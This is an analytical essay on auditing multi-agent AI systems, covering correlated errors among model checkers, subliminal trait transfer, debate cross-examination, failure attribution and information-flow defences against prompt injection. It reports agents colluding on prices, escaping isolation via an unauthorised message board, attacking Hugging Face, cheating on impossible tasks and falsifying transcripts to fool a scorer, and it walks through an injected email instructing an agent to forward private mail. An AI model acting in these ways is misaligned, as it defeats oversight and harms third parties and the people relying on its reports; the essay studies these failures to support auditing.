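An auditor who can't read what components send each other may still be able to ask several of them the same question and compare the answers. Developers do something similar when they have three models check a step and accept it if all three approve. The strength of this evidence depends on why the models agree.

### Three checkers and one blind spot

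Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of a component's errors, and a step passes only if none of them flags it. If they miss errors independently, all three miss a given error with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that one error in twenty is of a kind that all three miss. Perhaps every model takes the phrase "control capsule" to mean a placebo, even when the capsule contains an older drug. Each checker still misses 10% of errors overall, so it must miss about 5.3% of the other kinds. The chance that an error gets past all three is then

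$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.0501.$$

About 501 of the 10,000 errors now get past all three checkers, 50 times as many as before, although each checker's own miss rate hasn't changed. Adding a second checker reduces the share of missed errors from 10% to about 5.3%, and adding a third reduces it to 5.0%. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would not bring it below 5%.

Testing the checkers one at a time can't distinguish these two cases, so a developer has to give all three the same known errors. If the developer plants 300 errors, independent checkers should jointly miss about 0.3 of them on average, compared with 15 if they share the blind spot. Even a small test would therefore be informative, but only about the kinds of error the developer thought to plant.

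Disagreement is easier to interpret than agreement. If two checkers give opposite verdicts on the same step, at least one is wrong, however similar they are.

### Twenty-seven programs for one radar problem

Engineers have relied on agreement between separately written programs for decades. The Airbus A310, for example, used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. The case for this approach, N-version programming, assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

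Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. The programs then ran on a million random tests. Six never failed, and even the worst got more than 99% right. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. Given their individual failure rates, only about 127 tests would have had multiple failures if the programs had failed independently.

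About half of the faults affected more than one program. In one case, programmers had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line. One way is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of those values. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, because the specification was clear. Using programmers from two universities didn't help much, as every shared fault in their preliminary analysis involved programs from both.

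In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million tests. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 115. Many of the faulty programs used the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them.

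Voting still helped by removing unusual errors, but it left the common ones. A single program failed 387 tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131. However, one bad program, which two better ones could easily outvote, failed 10,469 tests and accounted for more than half of the single-program average. About 68% of trios never failed, but most of the others failed 419 tests, the maximum for any trio.

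How much voting helps depends a lot on which programs are in the vote. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that twelve models wrote for 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the programs in a vote, the vote achieved less than 30% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

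### How often language models make the same mistake

Errors also coincide when models answer questions instead of writing programs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a public leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the three wrong options at random. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for the company.

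Using different suppliers gives limited assurance, because their models can make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues found no public statement of a direct relationship between them. On those questions, an auditor who consulted both models would have learned almost nothing from the second.

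Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that adjusts for accuracy, because two accurate models will often agree simply by being right. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracies would agree, the measure is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

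For example, if two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and are independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.653. If they instead agree on 80% of questions, $\kappa$ is about 0.42. The full version of the measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. They also had nine models judge the written answers of others without access to the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked a small Qwen model's answers as correct 71% of the time and a Llama model's 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate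 (51% against 41% on the multiple-choice version). A checker that solves a problem itself and compares answers will approve a wrong answer if it made the same mistake.

Those models are now old, but newer ones seem to have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models decide which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They summarised each group by its effective number of judges,

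$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho},$$

where $n$ is the actual number and $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. This is the number of independent judges whose average error rate would be equally precise. The table gives results on 400 pairs of responses.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
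| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three strongest models came from different companies, yet their errors coincided 7.7 times as often as they would have if they were independent. Errors were about as correlated between frontier models from different companies as among three Gemini models. The error correlation between a frontier model and a small one was only 0.07, so adding the small models doubled the effective number of independent models. But adding them didn't produce the best vote on these pairs, because the small models were wrong much more often. An auditor might do better to treat a small model's objection as a reason to look again than to give it an equal vote.

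Raising a single checker's miss rate to the power of the effective number can underestimate the joint miss rate. The three checkers with a shared blind spot have an error correlation of about 0.47 and an effective number of 1.5. They jointly miss 5% of errors, while $0.1^{1.5}$ gives about 3%. A developer who needs the joint miss rate should measure it directly.

Shared errors also distort significance tests. In one example from Hossain and colleagues, ten judges compared two systems by each voting on 100 pairs of responses. The difference between the systems was significant when the 1,000 votes were treated as independent ($z = 2.03$), but not when each pair was treated as a single observation ($z = 1.52$).

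Even a unanimous verdict can be fairly weak evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would almost never all give the same wrong answer. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the 29 may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. They are still errors if the auditor wants to know what people would conclude.

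Anderson recommends choosing monitors from a different model family than the agents they monitor. The main concern is that something in a shared environment might make many copies of one model misbehave at once, and a different model is less likely to respond in the same way. That advice seems sound, but the measurements suggest that the fact that a monitor comes from a different company is poor evidence that it will catch ordinary mistakes.

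### Traits passed on through numbers

One reason for models to agree is that one of them learned from the other, and this can happen through data that looks irrelevant. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love cats.
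2. The teacher continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. A program discards any output that contains something other than numbers.
4. A "student" model, which never receives the instruction, trains on the remaining lists.
5. Researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports a replication in which the student named cats in 91.1% of its answers. The same model named them in 3.1% of answers before training and 2.9% after training on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.

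Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on a common starting point, and Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, gives a version of the mathematics. Suppose that teacher and student start with identical weights, and that the teacher's weights change by a small amount $\Delta$ when it acquires the trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is in the direction $J^\top J \Delta$, averaged over the inputs. To find how far this goes in the teacher's direction, we multiply by $\Delta^\top$:

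$$\Delta^\top J^\top J \Delta = \|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

The step can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. This argument no longer works if the student starts with different weights, because its outputs then differ from the teacher's for many other reasons.

Subliminal transfer between models is much stronger when they share a starting point, but it can occur without one. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between small models with different initial weights, training data, sizes and architectures. Among students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every comparison student, the probability of naming the animal typically rose by 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model. It rose by 0.8 points when both the initial weights and the order of the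 training data differed. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama student that learned from a Qwen teacher's numbers named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student.

Abilities can transfer too. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a student model on answers to ordinary instructions, written by a teacher model that was better at counting letters. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose by 32.5 points in the best setup. A student built on a different model from the teacher's scored 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%.

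The effect is also unreliable, so a student won't necessarily pick up its teacher's traits. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the standard method had a meaningful effect on only one of four models. Nief and colleagues found that the effect usually disappeared if the system prompt in the test differed from the one in training. They also found that it appeared when they trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small number of added weights, but disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did get transfer from full training in one small model, so LoRA isn't essential.

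All these experiments involve training, so they don't show that an agent can acquire a preference during a run by reading another agent's numbers alone. The results matter to an auditor when a checker has trained on outputs from the model it checks, or when both have learned from the same teacher. Removing suspicious text from the training data won't make the checker independent. In one of Madl's experiments, students learned from a teacher that favoured a particular company. Madl excluded the company's name from the students' training targets, but the average probability they gave the name still rose to 0.40. If a checker and a classifier both favour trials from a famous hospital, they may have learned that preference from the same teacher, in which case their agreement isn't independent evidence.

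### The same branch name and the same price

Agents running on one model can also make the same choice when there are many alternatives. Anthropic asked 30 agents, all started at the same time, to build a game together, and 18 of them created a code branch called "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to each create something impressive, more than half built either a program that renders images by tracing light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects failed in similar ways, although they could have warned each other.

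When 18 agents choose the same branch name, their agreement is weaker evidence that the name is good than 18 independent choices would be. The agents had the same weights and nearly the same instructions, so one agent's choice was already a good predictor of the others'. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more because they will have different contexts and won't all be Claude.

Agreement can also come from seeing other agents' answers. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026), four agents considered a question one after another. Later agents treated the first agent's reasoning as strong confirmation, so a slight initial bias grew along the chain. An auditor counting the final opinions would see four agents agree, though three were partly repeating the first.

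Removing direct messages isn't enough to stop agents from coordinating. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a pricing game where each had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents started to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still used the public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny.

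Anthropic describes this as collusion, which is plausible given what the agents did when they could talk. Matching prices alone wouldn't prove collusion, because fierce competition between sellers with equal costs would also lead to equal prices, but it would push those prices down towards the wholesale cost. Either way, the listings board is a problem for an auditor because the agents could see each other's choices, so their agreement wasn't independent.

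### What separated respondents make possible

So far, agreement has been useful only if errors are independent, which is hard to achieve with models that share an origin. Complexity theory offers another way to use several respondents, which allows them to share an origin, plan together in advance and lie, as long as they can't communicate once questioning starts.

In this theory, a verifier with limited time questions provers with unlimited computing power. A prover should be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, but have only a small chance of convincing it of a false one. In 1990, Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with one prover can check exactly the problems in the class PSPACE. These are the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. That same year, László Babai, Lance Fortnow and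 Carsten Lund proved that a verifier with several separated provers can check exactly the problems in NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long, and so too long for the verifier to read in full.

A toy example shows why separation helps. Two components claim they can colour the corners of a triangle red and blue so that no two corners share a colour, which is impossible. If the auditor asks both whether they can do it, both can answer "yes", and their agreement proves nothing. Instead, the auditor picks a random side of the triangle and asks the first component for the colours of its two corners, then asks the second component for the colour of one of those corners, also picked at random.

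The second component doesn't know which side the auditor picked, so it needs a colour ready for each corner. With three corners and two colours, at least two corners must match. There is a one-in-three chance that the auditor picked the side between them. In that case, the first component has to give two different colours to avoid immediate rejection, and therefore contradicts the second component on at least one corner. The auditor has at least an even chance of having asked about that corner. So each round exposes the lie with probability at least

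$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac16.$$

The chance of surviving 20 rounds with new random questions is at most $(5/6)^{20}$, or about 2.6%.

If the second component can learn which side the auditor picked, the two components can agree on a pair of colours for that side that always passes the check. The same is true if one component answers both questions in the same context. In the general theory, provers that can communicate freely are equivalent to a single prover, so the verifier can again check only problems in PSPACE.

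Every problem in PSPACE is also in NEXP. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. If they were equal, separating the provers would not increase the range of problems a verifier can check.

The guarantee comes from random questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. An auditor of the placebo pipeline could similarly ask one component to list and describe a trial's arms, and ask another what the patients in one randomly chosen arm received. But two separated components could still give the same wrong answer if they misread the paper in the same way. The theorem rules this out only for claims that the verifier can reduce to exact questions with checkable answers, and nobody has such a reduction for most questions about a medical paper.

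### Cross-examining a copy

Researchers have applied the same idea to AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 and showed that, in an idealised version, a judge with limited time could decide any problem in PSPACE. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described a weakness they found in experiments with people. A dishonest debater can make an ambiguous statement and then choose its meaning later, depending on the objection.

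Suppose a debater argues that a trial used a placebo because one group received a "control capsule". If the opponent asks whether the capsule looked like the real treatment, the debater can say it was a matching capsule with no drug in it. If the opponent instead points out that the capsule contained an older drug, the debater can say "control" only ever meant the comparison group, and either reply would be reasonable by itself.

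Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater as it was just after the original statement. The opponent asks the copy whether the capsule contained a drug. The copy hasn't seen the later objection, so it can't tailor its answer to avoid that objection. The judge can hold the debater to the copy's answer. In the idealised model, this expands the class of problems the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, for the same reason a second prover does.

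The common origin helps here because a copy with the same weights and the same context up to that point is a good guide to what the debater meant by "control capsule", whereas a different model might honestly interpret the term in another way. Developers should therefore use the same model in a separate context to cross-examine a component, but look for models that make different mistakes when they want independent checkers.

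Models can answer the same question differently each time, so a single contradiction could be due to chance, and the judge may need to question several copies. The copies also have to be separate. If the agent software saves notes between sessions, a copy could read about the objection before answering. A shared cache can cause the same problem, like the server caches that kept text from abandoned lines of work. The transcript would still look like an honest cross-examination, with consistent answers from two apparently separate copies.

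## Reconstructing what happened after a failure

When a pipeline gives a wrong answer, its developer needs to find out which component went wrong and at which step. Researchers call this failure attribution. In an isolated pipeline with four short steps, the developer can often do this by reading the records in order. Once the components share notes or files, a failure can have several causes, or no cause that lies in a single step.

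### Correct one step and run it again

The standard test for a cause is to imagine correcting one step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run after someone corrects what component $i$ did at step $t$. The mistake is decisive if

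$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0.$$

Everything before step $t$ stays as it was, and the later steps adapt to the correction.

Suppose the extractor in the placebo pipeline lists a "control capsule" as a placebo, although the capsule contained an older drug. If the classifier receives only the list, it makes no mistake, and the extractor's step is the only one to correct. But if the paper is in a shared folder that the classifier and a final reviewer can also open, either of them could have caught the error. All three steps are then decisive, because correcting any one of them would give the right answer.

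Researchers disagree about whether to blame the extractor or the reviewer. Zhang and colleagues blame the component that made the earliest decisive mistake, which here is the extractor. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would blame the reviewer if catching such errors was its job, because the run was still recoverable until the reviewer missed the error. Both rules are reasonable, but a developer would improve the extractor under the first and the reviewer under the second.

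There may also be no single decisive step. If two components each write the same false note, correcting one leaves the other in place and the answer stays wrong. *DCFA* (2026) deals with joint causes by choosing the correction that reduces the failure most, but here neither correction alone reduces it at all. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) can divide the responsibility with Shapley values, which average the effect of correcting a step over every possible order of corrections. Only the second correction fixes the answer, and each step is corrected second in half of the orders, so each gets half the responsibility.

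*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harder case, in which every action was reasonable but their interaction caused harm. Better records don't help there because no single step was decisive. The group votes that went wrong because agents never mentioned their private facts may be an example.

### How often models find the right step

Zhang and colleagues built the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, one designed by hand and the rest generated automatically. Three experts spent 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, labelling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

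GPT-4o correctly named the agent responsible for the failure in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole log at once. It named the right step in at most 14.2% of cases, when it read one step at a time. Random guessing would have been right about 21% of the time for the agent and 12% for the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, GPT-4o almost never found the right step. The results were more useful in aggregate, because every method correctly identified which agent in the hand-designed system caused the most failures. A developer could use this to decide which component to improve without knowing what went wrong in a particular run.

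Accuracy has improved a lot since then. The table gives some of the best results from 2026.

| Benchmark | Failures tested | Right component | Right step | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | 69.6% | 46.2% | Luo and colleagues |
| TraceElephant | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% | Chen and colleagues |
| LongRCA | 1,140 | 52.3% | 23.6% | Luo and colleagues |
| Who&When Pro | 1,251 | not reported | 91.4% | Jin and colleagues |

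The high score in the last row comes from Who&When Pro, which is an easier test. Its creators replayed the beginning of a recorded run and injected one error, so every failure has one known cause. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also trained its method on other failures from the same benchmark. Without that training, GPT-5.6 Luna found the right step 64% of the time. Single-agent runs are easier still, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left them out of its tests because methods already get nearly all of them right. On Who&When, the *ReCast* method, trained on a separate collection of failures, found the right step in 45% of the automatically generated systems' failures and 33% of the hand-designed system's.

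LongRCA's logs average 156 steps, which is probably closer to a long agent run. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) came within five steps of the labelled step in 36% of cases. An auditor who read the 11 steps around the predicted one would so read about 7% of an average log and find the labelled step about a third of the time. The prediction is a useful starting point, but an auditor would need more than this to complete an investigation.

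A model can sometimes find the step responsible for a failure more often when it reads less of the log. Luo and colleagues start from the final answer and work backwards through handoffs between agents and recurring distinctive numbers or phrases. They show the model those steps in detail and only an outline of the rest. On LongRCA with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, this used 22,000 tokens per failure and found the right step 21.8% of the time. Having the same model go through the log step by step used 950,000 tokens and found it 7.6% of the time. But a method that follows visible handoffs can miss an influence that leaves no trace in the text, such as leftover state in a server's cache.

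### Missing inputs and disagreeing experts

Part of the difficulty is that the logs in Who&When contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues judged that the logs alone were not enough for developers to reliably attribute at least 21% of those failures. For their own benchmark, TraceElephant, they recorded each component's full input and details of the system's design. This information raised their method's accuracy in finding the right step from 17% to 30%, and in naming the right component from 54% to 66%. In a pipeline with a shared store, a full record would also need to include the version of each file that a component read.

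These figures are for a model that was given the correct answer to the task, which auditors often lack. When Chen and colleagues withheld the answer, step accuracy fell from 30% to 26%.

The labels are also less certain than a single accuracy figure suggests. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently labeled every step in 289 logs. They differed on which steps had caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst who expected the agents to start with a web search blamed a different step from an analyst who thought they could start by writing code. The paper concludes that models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks implied, since a benchmark with one label per failure marks some reasonable answers as wrong. This is probably true, but it is not very reassuring for an audit. If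 three experts can reasonably blame different steps, a report that blames only one step is overconfident, whether a person or a model wrote it.

### Restarting an agent from every step

A more direct approach is to carry out the counterfactual test instead of imagining it. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with a coding agent that fixes bugs in real software. They took 47 failed runs, restored the agent and its files at many points in each run, and let it continue repeatedly from each point. If $h_t$ is everything that happened up to step $t$, the share of successful continuations estimates

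$$V(h_t) = P(\text{success} \mid h_t),$$

and the loss at step $t$ is $V(h_{t-1}) - V(h_t)$. The decisive step is the one with the largest loss.

In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when a file search led it to the wrong part of the program. A step check would probably have passed that search, because searching for a file is sensible. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came at or before the agent's first edit.

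Four models read the same runs and tried to identify the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the decisive step. At 66% of the steps they named, the agent's chance of success hadn't fallen. The two newest models found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A model reading a failed run can nearly always find something that looks wrong, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a cause.

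In 30 of the 47 runs, the failure had no single cause, and the agent's chance of success fell gradually over many steps. Simulations suggested that even the full set of restarts, about 276 per run, would identify the exact decisive step only 28% of the time. Shen and colleagues could be more confident about when a run had become hopeless. In all 47 runs, they found a point after which the chance of success was below 15%, with 95% confidence at each point tested. An audit may do better to report that point, since this doesn't require blaming the whole failure on one step.

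These were single agents built on fairly small models, and all four judges came from OpenAI. Pipelines whose components share information should be harder to test this way, because restarting one component also means restoring the shared store and the state of the other components.

### When the restored run is a different run

A rerun is evidence only if it starts from the same state as the original. Shen and colleagues couldn't reproduce 24 of the 94 runs they tried, mainly because the programs printed values that varied from run to run.

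Sometimes the difference between a restored run and the original is harder to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers. Once this was saved too, every copy matched the original. The final scores were the same either way, so a developer who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed program in place of a language model, and it is unclear how much such differences would affect a real agent.

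A shared store makes it harder to decide what to correct. Suppose an agent posts a false finding and another agent edits three files because of it. If the auditor corrects the post but keeps the edited files, the rerun starts from a situation that would not have occurred. To measure the false finding's full effect, the auditor has to rerun everything from just before the agent posted it.

The effect of inherited work can be large. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, a benchmark in which agents fix several bugs in the same codebase. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each fix started from a correct codebase, but only 36.5% when they inherited the earlier work. *ChainSWE* attributes 48% of the failures on later bugs to the inherited code. An auditor who examined only the failed run would have missed the cause of about half of those failures.

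### A wrong memory that surfaces weeks later

When an assistant keeps memory between sessions, a failure can appear even longer after its cause. The assistant may store a user's preference correctly, overwrite it with a wrong update, and give a bad answer many sessions later. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemTrace* that a chronological log doesn't show which entries contributed to which answers. They studied records that could run to tens of megabytes, and considered it too expensive to rerun everything after each possible correction.

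They instead recorded the inputs and outputs of every operation that wrote, changed, retrieved or used a memory. On 160 failures from four memory systems, GPT-5.4 found the faulty operation 19% of the time when it read the history all at once, 38% when it followed the links between operations, and 46% when it searched a text version of the records without the links. Detailed records seem to have helped more than the links between them, at least for this model. Few memory systems keep good records of this kind, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) calls the provenance of memories underdeveloped.

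### Six days at OpenAI

The largest public attempt to reconstruct a multi-agent failure followed an incident in July 2026. Roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and, in unusual detail, how far to trust them.

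The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million entries from the board. Most of the entries were fragments of roughly 6,000 files, and about 63,000 were separate messages. The first 285 or so transcripts that OpenAI provided came from a search for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way can't show how many agents used the board but stayed out of the attack. For the investigators' last visit, OpenAI added a set of 1,196 transcripts that it had selected by searching for use of the board.

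To check how complete this collection was, Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 is quite informative however many messages there are, because if 5% of the messages had come from agents outside the collection, the chance of tracing all 100 would be $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. But most transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents had done on the board.

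In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent falsified the log so that it showed a different command from the one that ran. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, but they might have missed a careful one. The investigators also saw agents try to edit or delete messages on the board, though none appeared to succeed.

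Even accurate records were hard to understand. Wijk and colleagues first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a stage of a joint project, and learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent. Short extracts often made no sense without a lot of the surrounding transcript, so a person couldn't quickly check a quotation used to support a claim.

The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of model access that OpenAI provided free. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages. They made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. About 5% of the agents in the incident also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the analysis agents could have shared blind spots with some of the agents they studied. Wijk and colleagues didn't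 catch the analysis agents lying but couldn't rule it out. They thought a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but no person could have read that much material in six days.

### Which problems came from sharing?

Much of this difficulty was due to scale. If 1,300 agents had each worked alone for days, their transcripts would have been just as long, and the investigators would still have needed unreliable AI analysts to read them. But the investigators could have divided up the transcripts and studied each one separately, and a random sample would have represented the rest fairly well.

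Sharing made the transcripts depend on one another. Any of the 1,200 agents could have influenced any other, which makes about 720,000 pairs of agents. While one agent was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. A random sample of 30 agents would have a 2.5% chance of including that agent, yet 9 of the 30 the investigators sampled had received work that originated with it. They could discover this only by tracing messages from one transcript to another. An agent's original instructions also explained less of what it did, because it was acting partly on requests from other agents.

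Missing timestamps also became a bigger problem. The transcripts recorded roughly when each agent started and stopped, but not when it took each action. When an agent works alone, the order of its steps is usually enough. But to find out whether one agent acted because of another's message, an investigator needs to know whether the message came first, and Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct those times approximately. Sharing also contributed to the falsified records, because agents developed the methods together and passed them on through the board.

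Some agents with identical tasks formed teams on the board, so if several had succeeded, their test results wouldn't have been independent.

It is hard to say which step caused the attack. One agent started the main message board, unaware that others had set up a less popular one about five hours earlier. If it had never posted, the others might have used the earlier board or started another. The investigators couldn't test this because they had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents.

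Two conditions outside the agents' control look like more likely causes. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, which led them to look for ways to cheat. All the agents also installed software through one service that didn't keep its users' activity separate, which is how they found each other. Correcting either condition would probably have done more to prevent the failure than correcting any one agent's message, but an attribution method that only chooses among the agents' steps can't identify either one.

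## Designs that keep step checks valid when information is shared

Checking the OpenAI agents one at a time would not have closed the route through which they found each other. Developers can close some routes before a run starts and make others visible to an auditor. Each restriction makes some claim about the run easier to defend, but most also make the pipeline worse in some way.

### Labels that travel with the data

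Information-flow control attaches a label to every piece of data and uses the labels to decide what the data may influence. With AI agents, its main purpose is to stop prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a Microsoft system called Fides. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some emails and send the summary to a manager, but one email tells the agent to forward private mail to an attacker. Fides handles this in three stages:

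1. **Labelling.** A program marks each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. The user's request is trusted, and the text of the emails is not.
2. **Propagation.** Data made from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels, $\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y$. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Cara may read one document and Bob, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bob and Cara may read a summary of both.
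3. **Checking.** Before the agent uses a tool, a program compares the labels with a policy. A typical policy allows a payment only if the decision came from a trusted context, and allows the agent to send data only to people who may read it.

Under these rules alone, an agent could do very little after reading its first email. Fides therefore hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. The planner sees only a name for each email and can pass that name to a tool. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and writes the summary. The planner then sends the summary to the manager without seeing it. The malicious email could still ruin the summary, but it couldn't make the agent write to the attacker.

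Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. The completion rates below are averages over the four areas.

| | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 152 | 84% |
| Fides, no policy checks | 21 | 61% |
| Basic agent with policy checks | 0 | 42% |
| Fides with policy checks | 0 | 50% |

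The policy checks stopped every attack, even for the basic agent, but they made the agents less useful. Hiding the data recovered some of that usefulness. With the stronger model o1, Fides's task completion rate was 16 percentage points higher than that of a basic agent with the same checks.

If the log shows that an agent was in a trusted context when it decided to make a payment, an auditor can rule out an email's wording as the cause without having to judge the wording. A decision made in a trusted context can still be poor, as in one banking task where every label was correct and the agent broke no policy. The agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction, but it changed the password because one payment was large, without looking at the payments' hidden descriptions.

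Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a successor to Fides whose planner can see the policies and plan around them. With o3-mini, it completed 59% of AgentDojo tasks without asking a person for approval, compared with 50% for Fides and 24% for an agent that needs approval for every consequential action. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email, so an email containing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. The user is then approving the source and may never look at the ten actions. Kolluri and colleagues also point out that people still need to review for ordinary mistakes, because information-flow control doesn't stop a model from making things up or misreading a request.

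### Writing the plan before reading the data

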